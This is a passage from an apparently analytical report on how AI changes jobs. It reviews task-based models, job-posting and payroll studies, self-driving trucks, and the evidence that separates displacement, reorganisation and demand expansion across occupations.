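With one task automated, the break-even machine quality is 0.42. At a machine quality of 0.8, output is highest with two tasks automated.

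Pay tends to rise with output because the consultant contributes more, but the firm also has to pay for the machine. If a unit of output is worth $1,000 and the machine in the second row costs $300, the value left after paying for it rises from $1,000 to about $1,600. If the machine costs $900, the value left stays at about $1,000. Pay may also fail to rise if many other people could do the remaining tasks, and the argument no longer applies once machines do all four tasks.

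In the model, doubling the time spent on work always doubles its quality. This overstates the benefit of extra time, since a client meeting doesn't become four times as good when it gets four times as many hours. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the break-even machine quality in the example would be 0.65 instead of 0.42.

The employer must also want better work. A firm satisfied with the old output of 1 needs only 32 hours of the consultant's time after automating one task at a quality of 0.8, so it could manage with 19% fewer consultants. If the machine were as good as the consultant, the figure would be 25%, the same as in a simple count of tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. That holds in the example if the machine is somewhat worse than the consultant or if buyers value higher quality,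 but the loss would exceed 25% if the machine were better than the consultant and there were no demand for better work.

In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), work loses some of its meaning when a machine could do it, even if a person still does. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to compensate, so the higher pay only offsets the loss. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss themselves. The extra labour cost can also make automation more likely.

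### How firms redraw job boundaries

In the O-ring model, a job's remaining tasks stay together, but a firm can also move tasks between jobs. In Gans's model of job boundaries, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so the firm again weighs the waste of using a skilled worker for simpler tasks against the cost of handing those tasks to someone else.

Suppose a radiologist who costs $150 an hour spends two hours a week checking an AI system's performance, which costs $300. A technician who costs $50 an hour could do the same checks in two hours but would need extra time to learn about the patients. If the extra time is five hours, the technician costs $350 and the radiologist keeps the task. If a new AI tool summarises the patients' histories and cuts the extra time to three hours, the technician costs $250 and the hospital gives the technician the task, so both jobs change even though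 the tool automates none of the checks.

Automating part of a job can narrow or widen the job. Gans finds that automation splits the job when the machine has a standardised interface, because other people can easily take over the tasks before and after the automated one. It tends to widen the job when operating the machine requires knowledge that the worker already has. Firms may also change how they divide tasks between jobs substantially for a small saving, so a big change in job descriptions is not evidence of a big gain in productivity.

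How employers divide tasks between jobs affects which skills they pay for. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could create a broad clinical role that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could divide these tasks between a senior clinician and a specialist. In both cases, the skill of classifying images might lose its value. Comparing radiologists' pay before and after automation as if the job had stayed the same could miss much of the effect.

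AI can also remove the points at which people check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the scientist checks only the draft. Adding another step to the chain requires no extra check, so a firm may give AI a step that, taken alone, would be better done by a person. Because one improvement can make a much longer chain worthwhile, jobs may stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. Some data support the idea of chains. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, workers use AI for fewer of those steps when they are more scattered. However, a GPT model estimated the order of the steps in each occupation, so the test depends partly on how well those estimates match the way people work.

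Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 British civil service vacancies and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do. Differences between tasks in the same role accounted for 65% of the variation in exposure. Profession and grade together explained only 4%, so two people in the same profession and grade may face very different changes.

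Ledingham and colleagues use this variation to sort roles into four groups. If AI could do 70% of every task in a role, little would remain to build a new job around, so the role would be in the "displacement" group. If AI could do all of seven out of ten equally important tasks and none of the other three, average exposure would be the same, but the three tasks left to people could form the core of a new job, so the role would be in the "augmentation" group. Roles with lower average exposure are "concentrated" if that exposure comes from a few highly exposed tasks and "insulated" if it does not. This is a plausible way to separate at-risk from reorganised jobs without estimating demand, but the evidence so far is weak. Roles with higher average exposure had fewer job postings from the second year after ChatGPT's release. Roles with more varied exposure seemed to do somewhat better, but the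 difference was not statistically significant in the main tests.

In the same study, an AI model redesigned 10,000 roles. In the redesigned roles, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while checking work, much of it produced by AI, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. The model mostly filled the freed time with routine reporting and monitoring. In a second exercise with 80 teams, it cut the number of distinct roles by 17.7% and headcount by 6.4%, with the losses in junior and middle grades. The instructions for this exercise included a reduction in headcount, so the result doesn't show how many people the teams needed. Managers might also make different choices, but an organisation that let AI redesign its jobs without specifying what people should do could end up with staff who mainly check AI output.

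### Removing easy tasks and removing expert tasks

Automation's effect on pay may depend on whether it removes the easy or the hard part of a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two groups of American office workers whose routine tasks were suitable for computers, using figures for 1980 and 2018 with wages adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
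| Main tasks computers took over | Filing, basic arithmetic and bookkeeping | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
| Main tasks left | Complex reconciliation and problem-solving | Counting and stocking |
| Average hourly wage | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |
| Employment | 1.62 million → 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million → 1.48 million (+175%) |

Autor and Thompson assume that workers can do any task up to their level of expertise, and that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't. When computers took over the hardest parts of inventory work, more people became able to do the job, so employment grew and competition held down wages. Computers took over easier tasks from accounting clerks, whose remaining work was harder on average, so fewer people qualified and wages rose.

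The explanation is more convincing for inventory clerks than for accounting clerks. Removing an easy task from a job does not disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones. The pool of qualified workers shrinks only if employers fill the freed time with harder work, or if some clerks had been doing mainly the easy task. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because productivity outgrew demand, but their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one. Average pay could also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left.

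Wider evidence comes from Autor and Thompson, who compared descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations and measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words were. Where required expertise rose, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. Their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* puts the wage gain at 18% for an increase in expertise of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks lost workers. Automation therefore affects employment by changing both the expertise required and the number of tasks, and these effects can offset each other when the tasks that disappear are the expert ones.

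The same task can be an easy part of one job and an expert part of another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads could help the professor and harm the assistant. The order in which tasks are automated also matters. Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work while the company hired very large numbers of people. Its robots may now remove the physical work, leaving fewer jobs, though more technical and better-paid ones.

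These results apply to whole occupations, but people within the same occupation can also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) gives the example of two lawyers, one of whom is best at processing documents and the other at working with clients. If AI processes the documents, the first loses an advantage, while the second spends more time working with clients.

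Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from the jobs and wages in a long-running US survey, then simulated the effects of language models automating tasks. In the simulation, people in highly exposed office jobs who specialised in processing information left and lost pay, while those who were good with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers who had previously avoided these jobs because of the information processing. Average wages in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people did the work. The simulation holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it isolates the effect of changing tasks but can't show how many jobs would remain after prices and demand adjusted.

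### Changes in job advertisements

Job advertisements can show whether employers are changing jobs or just hiring for different ones. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One AI model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting, and another applied the half-the-time test to each task. Average exposure, counting tasks that need extra software at half weight, reached 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered.

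The researchers grouped the postings by occupation, industry and seniority, and divided the change in average exposure since 2021 into three parts. A hypothetical economy with two jobs shows how the division works.

| | 2021 share of postings | 2021 exposure | Later share of postings | Later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Shop assistant | 50% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 |
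| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.32 |

The change in shares of hiring alone would have lowered average exposure by 0.04, and the change in analysts' tasks alone would have lowered it by 0.05. The actual fall was 0.08 rather than 0.09 because analysts' tasks changed while analysts became a smaller share of hiring, an interaction effect of +0.01.

To compare the three parts, Wang and colleagues added up their sizes, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. In the example, changed hiring would account for 40% of the movement, changed tasks for 50% and the interaction for 10%. The table shows their results from the third quarter of 2023 onwards.

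| Postings | Hiring shifts between jobs | Changed tasks within jobs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |

Reorganisation should show up as changed tasks within jobs, which occupation-level exposure scores would miss entirely. But the percentages are shares of a small change in average exposure, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards.

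Wang and colleagues conclude that senior jobs adjusted mainly through changes in hiring, while junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix. The contrast comes mostly from the interaction between hiring and task changes, as junior hiring grew in jobs whose exposure was falling and shrank in jobs whose exposure was rising. Task changes alone account for a smaller share of the adjustment among junior postings than among senior ones. The "intermediate" group consists of postings without clear wording about seniority. It makes up 87% of the sample, so it largely determines the overall result.

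AI is not the only possible cause. The shift in senior hiring away from exposed jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Higher interest rates could have reduced hiring in finance and technology, where exposure is high. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within each sector. The effect of hiring shifts shrank but did not disappear, and the effect of changed tasks stayed about the same. Remote jobs, which are unusually exposed, also fell from 6.1% to 5.1% of postings, perhaps partly because employers were calling staff back to the office.

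A job posting may not describe the work people end up doing. Employers write postings to attract applicants, often by adapting old ones, and may list tasks that hardly matter or omit tasks that everyone takes for granted. If a company's postings stop mentioning report-writing, its staff may have handed the reports to AI, or they may still write them. Postings also miss changes in existing employees' jobs, and a firm that reorganises its staff may not advertise at all.

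### What employers pay for particular tasks

*Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, 2026), a study for the payroll company ADP and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, examines how employers value different tasks. It links job postings to payroll records for about 7,000 workers in selected IT jobs at more than 600 employers from 2019 to 2025. It then estimates how pay varied with 25 work activities, allowing for age, gender, year and differences between companies.

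Designing databases, advising others on technology and directing technical work were associated with higher pay, while maintaining equipment, monitoring systems and diagnosing problems were associated with lower pay. Richardson and Wang found that five activities lost value between 2019–2022 and 2023–2025: diagnosing problems, developing models of systems or products, documenting technical work, setting up computer systems and explaining technical details. Developing models and explaining technical details were among the better-paid activities over the whole period, so the decline wasn't limited to routine work.

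AI could have lowered the value of documentation and explanation, which language models do well, but the study doesn't show that it did. The later period also includes the slump in technology hiring. Workers who design databases may earn more because they are more skilled in ways the data don't record. The tasks also come from job postings, which are an imperfect source. Richardson and Wang call the results an early proof of concept.

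ADP's Maria Black claims more broadly, in Edgecliffe-Johnson's interview *‘It’s an unbundling’*, that early indicators show tasks being unbundled within jobs rather than jobs disappearing. The IT study cannot support the claim that jobs aren't disappearing, because it measures what employers pay for tasks, not how many people they employ.

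## Roles largely insulated

OpenAI's rule classifies an occupation as insulated if its exposure to AI falls below a cutoff. The rule considers human necessity and demand only for occupations above the cutoff, so insulated jobs can have little in common. For example, firefighting and packing parcels are both mostly physical, but people care far more about having a human do the firefighting. If machines became good at both, packing would probably be at risk and firefighting reorganised.

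### Three kinds of low exposure

A low score can describe three situations, which differ in how long they are likely to last.

| Situation | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do the work | Fitting a kitchen in an old house | AI that can see and handle unfamiliar objects |
| AI could do the work, but people don't yet use it | A plumber's quotes and invoices | Cheaper or more convenient software |
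| Another technology is close to doing the work | Driving a truck between two depots | Reliable self-driving trucks |

Slow adoption explains little of OpenAI's insulated category. In Richmond's US averages, ChatGPT use covers 23% of the task time that AI could speed up in insulated occupations, about the same as in reorganised occupations (22%) and slightly less than in at-risk ones (26%). If use caught up completely, the average insulated occupation would still be well below the cutoff. The cutoff applies to theoretical exposure, so the category already excludes jobs that AI could mostly do but that hardly anyone uses it for, although Richmond suggests that the gap between theoretical and observed exposure separates genuine insulation from delayed diffusion.

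Delay matters more when a ranking relies on observed use, because an office clerk whose employer has not bought AI then appears nearly as insulated as a roofer. It also matters when theoretical ratings are old. Updating them for today's AI agents might raise a site manager's exposure from 40% to 60%, which would take the job out of the insulated category even if nothing on the building site had changed.

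Self-driving vehicles and robots don't affect most exposure scores, because the half-the-time test covers only language models and software built on them. In *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, Koca (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models judge which tasks language models could automate. Operating vehicles scored 21%, the joint lowest of 30 occupational groups, while business management scored 59%. Yet *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that Waymo's driverless taxis completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger, which raises the cost of each paid trip.

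Physical work keeps exposure low and is also the most common reason why a job needs a person. A robot that could do this work would change two of the framework's inputs, raising exposure and removing the need for a person, so an occupation could go straight from insulated to at risk without being reorganised first. Richmond accepts that progress in robotics could change physical necessity, but the present scores would not show such a change in advance.

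### Truck drivers, warehouse workers and consultants

Imas and a co-author argue that truck drivers and warehouse workers are in more danger than management consultants, although consultants have much higher exposure scores. The argument has four premises:

1. An employer saves a whole wage only by automating the last task that needs a person, so jobs with few tasks are the most attractive to automate.
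2. A long-haul driver does little except move the truck safely from one place to another, because other people handle logistics and loading. Many warehouse jobs are also narrow, consisting mainly of picking, packing, sorting or moving pallets.
3. Machines are close to doing these tasks reliably.
4. A consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on each other, so the firm still needs the consultant after AI takes over some of them.

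The second premise applies to fewer people than the roughly 3 million American truck drivers the essay cites. A driver who delivers to shops also unloads goods, finds somewhere to stop and deals with customers. Software that can drive on a motorway does not do those things, so local drivers' work is better protected than long-haul drivers' work.

Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving systems for trucks, provides a recent test of the third premise. It had five trucks operating in October 2025 and expected to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) set a target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The new fleet would run without the in-cab observer that a partner had asked for. An observer may reassure a customer,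 but employing one removes most of the saving on wages that the first premise relies on.

By July the second-generation trucks were on the road, and Aurora (2026) repeated that it expected to have hundreds of them this year. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports 440,000 autonomous miles by June, an agreement with the carrier Hirschbach for 500 trucks, and plans to raise production to 1,000 vehicles next year. Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the state's rules repealed.

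Growing from five trucks to 200 in little more than a year is fast, but the starting base is tiny. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Aurora's results, gives second-quarter revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million. It also reports that the company aims to earn more than $2 a mile for freight hauled in its own trucks, and annualised revenue of about $80 million once 200 trucks are running. To meet those targets, each truck would drive up to 200,000 miles a year. If a human driver covers 100,000 miles a year, 200 trucks would do the work of about 400 drivers. Another 1,000 trucks would raise that to 2,400 drivers, less than 0.1% of American truck drivers.

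Aurora's pricing also weakens the first premise, because the carrier does not keep the whole wage it saves by not employing a driver. From 2027, Aurora plans to move customers to a subscription in which the carrier buys the truck and pays Aurora at least $0.85 a mile, or $85,000 over the 100,000 miles one driver might cover. Unless a driver costs much more than this, the carrier's gain must come mainly from running each truck for more hours and spreading its purchase price over more miles.

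Carriers have other reasons to buy driverless trucks, however. Paxton writes that drivers are increasingly hard to hire despite good wages, so the first driverless trucks may run on routes that carriers struggle to staff. Safety could matter even more. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) puts trucking-related deaths in the United States at over 5,000 a year. The Supreme Court has ruled that freight brokers, who match loads with carriers, can be liable for accidents caused by the carriers they book, and the largest broker recently lost a $604 million suit. If driverless trucks crash less, brokers may prefer them at the same price.

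Self-driving trucks have long seemed close to widespread use, as Paxton notes, and many earlier companies failed. The industry now has paying customers and production plans, so the third premise is stronger than it was a few years ago. For most drivers, the danger is still more in the 2030s than in 2027, and it applies first to long motorway routes in states with permissive rules and good weather.

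The evidence for warehouses is thinner. Imas and a co-author point to "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very few workers, but don't say how many exist or how many jobs they have replaced. Companies design these buildings for machines. To convert an ordinary warehouse, an employer would have to replace the shelving, the layout and perhaps the building, so jobs may disappear mainly as new warehouses replace old ones. Job losses may also be gradual because warehouse workers share a pool of work, unlike a lone clerk in a small office.

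### When an electrician's pay changes but the work does not

AI can affect an insulated occupation without changing any of its tasks. Workers who lose office jobs may train for it, AI may make it easier to learn, and its customers may become richer or poorer. Richmond acknowledges that the framework does not fully capture wage effects across the economy, spillovers between occupations or feedback through incomes.

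In a hypothetical town, 1,000 electricians each earn $40 an hour. Customers spend a fixed $40,000 per working hour on their labour, so hourly pay is $40,000 divided by the number of electricians. Everyone who qualifies finds work, and nobody leaves the trade.

| What happens | Electricians | Customers' spending per hour | Hourly pay | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | $40,000 | $40.00 | |
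| 100 former office workers retrain | 1,100 | $40,000 | $36.36 | −9% |
| AI shortens training and another 150 join | 1,250 | $40,000 | $32.00 | −20% |
| The same, and customers become richer | 1,250 | $50,000 | $40.00 | 0% |
| The same, but customers become poorer | 1,250 | $36,000 | $28.80 | −28% |

The electricians do the same tasks in every row, so their exposure score never changes. How far pay falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how readily customers buy more when labour gets cheaper. The fixed total in the table implies an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first 100 newcomers would cut pay by 17%, and with an elasticity of 2 they would cut it by 5%.

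Licences and apprenticeships would slow the newcomers down, and AI may not help them with every part of the job. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, used language models to estimate how much AI reduces the skill each task requires. The reductions were largest for time management, writing, judgement and critical thinking, and smallest for installing, repairing and maintaining equipment. AI might therefore help a trainee find out why a circuit keeps failing, but help much less with running cable through a wall. Even so, Richmond expects AI to let less experienced workers solve harder problems in the field, and diagnosis often distinguishes an experienced electrician from a new one.

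### Where workers go when occupations change

The table assumes office workers become electricians, but people could also move the other way. Koca, and separately Althoff and Reichardt, study moves between occupations with models in which workers choose based on their abilities, the pay and the cost of switching. These models can show how a change in one occupation affects others, which exposure scores can't.

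Koca estimated workers' abilities from German employment records for 1998–2021, sorting people into four types by their wages and job histories. In Koca's model, AI is free and does automatable tasks completely, workers spend the time they save on their other tasks, and there is no unemployment. If AI does 59% of the tasks, as in business management, each worker produces 2.4 times as much. In vehicle operation, where AI does 21% of the tasks, each worker produces 1.3 times as much.

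The largest flow of workers is out of insulated jobs in manufacturing and construction and into exposed ones in business, law and administration. Output per worker rises most in exposed occupations, and prices fall by less than output per worker rises, so these occupations pay better and attract people. Workers who are about equally able in many occupations do better than specialists because they lose little by moving.

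This result depends on how easily buyers can replace one occupation's output with another's. In Koca's equations, if no workers change occupations, pay in an occupation changes in proportion to M^(1 − 1/ρ), where M is the factor by which output per worker rises and ρ is the elasticity of substitution between outputs. Growth in the whole economy also raises all pay by the same proportion. The figures below leave out that common increase.

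| Elasticity of substitution | Pay in business management | Pay in vehicle operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +56% | +13% |
| 0.5 | −59% | −21% |

At an elasticity of 2, drivers have a reason to move into office work. At 0.5, buyers want little extra office work however far its price falls, so office workers have a reason to leave. Koca assumes that outputs are easy to substitute. In a Danish study, Smeets, Tian and Traiberman assumed that sectors' outputs are hard to substitute and found that lower-income workers end up worse off in absolute terms. Koca thinks this assumption probably explains much of the difference in results.

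Althoff and Reichardt used American data on people's skills, jobs and wages, and set the elasticity at 1.57. Their model covers only generative AI and has no unemployment. AI in the model can speed up a task, automate it or make it easier for less skilled workers. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and total pay rises by about 50% in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance but falls in office support and in business and financial occupations.

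Average wages in building cleaning and maintenance rise more than in any other group, while employment there falls. AI lowers the skill needed for jobs that were previously out of cleaners' reach, and some cleaners presumably take them, leaving fewer people to compete for cleaning work. Where AI makes an occupation itself much easier, employment tends to grow and average pay tends to fall relative to other jobs.

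When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, at around a quarter of a worker's output, the average wage gain shrinks from 27.6% to 0.3%. Both models assume that people spend their income in the same proportions however rich they are. The models therefore can't show what would happen to waiters or cleaners if their better-paid customers lost work and cut back on restaurants and cleaning first.

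Changing occupations is also expensive. Koca estimates that leaving business management costs a worker about as much as the average wage, while leaving interior construction costs about a quarter of that. Managers who lose their jobs may therefore spend a long time looking for other office work before they retrain as electricians. They would be unemployed during that time, which neither model allows for, and electricians would lose customers before the former managers began competing with them for work.

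Althoff and Reichardt's results reverse Imas's ranking of management consultants and truck drivers, even though consultants have many tasks. In the occupational group that includes consultants, employment falls by 3% and wages stay flat, and business and financial occupations as a whole do worse than transport. The case for worrying more about truck drivers therefore depends on self-driving vehicles, which the model leaves out.

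### How long insulation lasts

Insulated occupations have not been safer for workers so far. Richmond found that their unemployment rate rose from 4.5% to 5.1% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, twice the increase in the other three categories. The rise is weak evidence of spillovers from AI, because interest rates, immigration policy and the business cycle also affect construction, restaurants and transport.

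Richmond warns against treating these occupations as "permanently insulated". "Insulated" can reasonably mean only that a particular technology is unlikely to take over most of an occupation's tasks within a stated period. In OpenAI's framework, the technology is language models and the period is the next few years. Electricians' pay can still fall even if their work is insulated in this sense.

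## What evidence would tell displacement, reorganisation and demand expansion apart

Employment figures are the easiest evidence to get about AI and jobs, but they can't show on their own which category an occupation belongs in. The number of people an occupation employs is its output divided by output per worker, so for small changes:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

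Very different combinations of the two can produce the same fall in employment. Here three invented occupations each lose 10% of their workers:

| Occupation | Output | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | 0% | +11% | −10% |
| Web designers | +20% | +33% | −10% |
| Kitchen fitters | −10% | 0% | −10% |

For changes this large, dividing is more accurate than subtracting (1.20 ÷ 1.33 = 0.90).

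Customers want no more proofreading than before, so higher productivity leads directly to fewer jobs. Web designers found many new customers, but their productivity grew even faster. Kitchen fitters lost work in a recession, and they will probably get it back when people start renovating again.

The calculation counts only what the occupation sells. If customers ask a chatbot to check their texts, proofreaders may sell 10% less while each one works as fast as before. Their figures match the kitchen fitters' exactly, although AI caused the loss. Travel agents and freelance writers lost work to customers in this way. An analyst can detect this kind of loss only by counting all the texts that get checked, including those that never reach a proofreader.

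### What each category predicts

Looking at more kinds of evidence narrows the possibilities. The table gives the expected changes for each of the four categories and for two situations unrelated to AI that can look similar.

| | Price | Quantity sold | Labour per unit | Headcount | Wages | Junior hiring | Task content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Falls | Little change | Falls | Falls | Flat or falling | Falls early | AI completes whole orders |
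| Reorganised | Falls | Rises a little | Falls | Flat or falling | Depend on which tasks go | Often falls | Changes, but people stay involved |
| Expanded | Falls | Rises a lot | Falls | Rises | Flat or rising | Rises, unless AI does beginners' work | May change |
| Insulated | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall if many newcomers arrive | Little change | Little change |
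| Independent rise in demand | Flat or rising | Rises | Little change | Rises | Rise | Rises | Little change |
| Recession | Flat or falling | Falls | Little change | Falls | Flat | Falls | Little change |

The at-risk row assumes that the occupation's own employers use the AI. If customers use it instead, the quantity sold falls and labour per unit may not change.

A fall in labour per unit of output is the best evidence that technology is involved, because it occurs in all three exposed categories but not in a typical recession. Few studies measure this by occupation. Most track headcount, wages or junior hiring, and if headcount and junior hiring fall while wages stay flat, that pattern fits an at-risk role, a reorganised role and a recession equally well.

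### Displacement or reorganisation

At-risk and reorganised occupations are hardest to tell apart when demand is inelastic, because in both the labour needed per unit of output falls, customers buy little more and jobs disappear.

Suppose two insurance offices each handle 10,000 claims a year with 100 clerks. Both introduce AI and cut their staff to 80, with no change in the number of claims. In one office, AI settles 2,000 claims from start to finish, and the clerks handle the other 8,000 as before. In the other, a clerk still decides every claim, but AI drafts the letters and each clerk handles 125 claims instead of 100. The two offices have the same prices, number of claims, headcount and output per worker.

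A record of who did what on each claim would distinguish the two offices, because a fifth of claims in the first involve no clerk, while every claim in the second involves one. As AI improves, it could settle more claims alone in the first office, but the second will need clerks for as long as a person must decide. Job advertisements, which Wang and colleagues used to study changing tasks, wouldn't reveal this difference if both offices asked for clerks who can work with AI.

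### A price effect or an independent rise in demand

It is also hard to tell whether an occupation, such as software development or radiology, is growing because AI made its output cheaper or because people wanted more of it anyway. Prices must fall for the first explanation to hold, but a fall in prices doesn't prove it, because demand may be rising for other reasons at the same time.

Suppose a town's web designers sell 1,000 websites a year at $1,000 each. After they start using AI, they sell 1,500 at $800. The elasticity of demand determines how many of the 500 extra sales come from the lower price.

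| Elasticity | Extra websites due to the lower price | Extra websites due to other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118 | 382 |
| 1.5 | 398 | 102 |
| 1.8 | About 500 | About 0 |

An analyst who assumes that the price cut caused all the extra sales will infer an elasticity of 1.8 and may wrongly predict another boom when prices fall again. To estimate the elasticity properly, the analyst needs a price change unrelated to demand. If a software supplier released its AI tool in some towns a year earlier than in others for technical reasons, the extra sales in the early towns would show how customers respond to price.

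### Job counts and unemployment rates

In the year to May 2025, employment fell by 0.2% in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The 18 occupations had about 10 million jobs and lost about 20,000. If they had grown as fast as total employment, they would have ended the year with about 100,000 more jobs than they did.

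The average combines very different occupations. Employment fell sharply for a second year among customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople, while the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew fast, presumably because of demand for health care. These figures cover only headcount, so we can't tell from them whether the shrinking occupations resemble the proofreaders, the web designers or the kitchen fitters.

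Changes in headcount also depend on which dates are compared. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) compared American employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It fell by about 2.6% in occupations with the lowest exposure score and rose by 9.3% in those with a score of 3.5, where the increase was 17.8% for men and 0.5% for women. These results are consistent with the BLS counts, since exposed occupations may have grown strongly up to 2022 and weakened afterwards.

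Richmond used unemployment rates to check OpenAI's categories:

| Category | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
| Reorganised | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| Expanded | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Insulated | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

The table is good evidence against mass layoffs in at-risk occupations up to early 2026, because if AI had put large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen faster in those occupations than in the others. It is weak evidence about hiring, because Richmond assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so graduates who have never had a job don't belong to any category. Unemployment is also a poor measure of displacement because it misses people who move to other work. A proofreader who loses work and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and if the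 shop then closes, the former proofreader is counted as an unemployed shop worker.

### Young workers in the ADP payrolls

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and divides occupations into fifths using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

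Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

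Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but these and the latest 19% can't be read as a trend, because the earlier figures came from a regression that allowed for changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison. By the simple comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, and they say this affected the regression estimates more than the simple comparison.

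The gap comes from hiring, as fewer young people started in exposed occupations. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Canada, where the chance of finding a job has diverged sharply between highly exposed and unexposed work but the rate of leaving jobs has not. This makes a wave of dismissals unlikely, but employers could still be displacing workers by using AI instead of filling vacancies.

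Base pay for young workers, including new recruits, has changed little with AI exposure. Pay may be slow to adjust, or the changes may be in bonuses and shares, which are not in the data and matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

The payroll study comes closest to separating at-risk from reorganised occupations when it uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated use. Use that complements the worker had no clear effect on this age group, and was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The result for automated use held up in later releases of Anthropic's data. These findings fit the idea that AI replaces some junior staff and assists senior ones, but the usage data cover chatbot conversations, and nobody knows whether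 the employers in the sample use AI the same way.

The study measures headcount, junior hiring and part of wages. Without data on prices, quantities or labour per unit of output, it can't show whether young workers fared worse because AI did their work or because firms needed less of that work done.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply beyond ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. In data up to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey, it was only 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, so the evidence is strongest for private office work. They differ mainly in education, health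 and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed according to the survey, but slightly slower according to the ADP data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference between the sources.

Administrative records covering more employers give a similar result. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The records show each worker's industry but not their occupation, so a software company's receptionists are counted in the same exposed group as its programmers.

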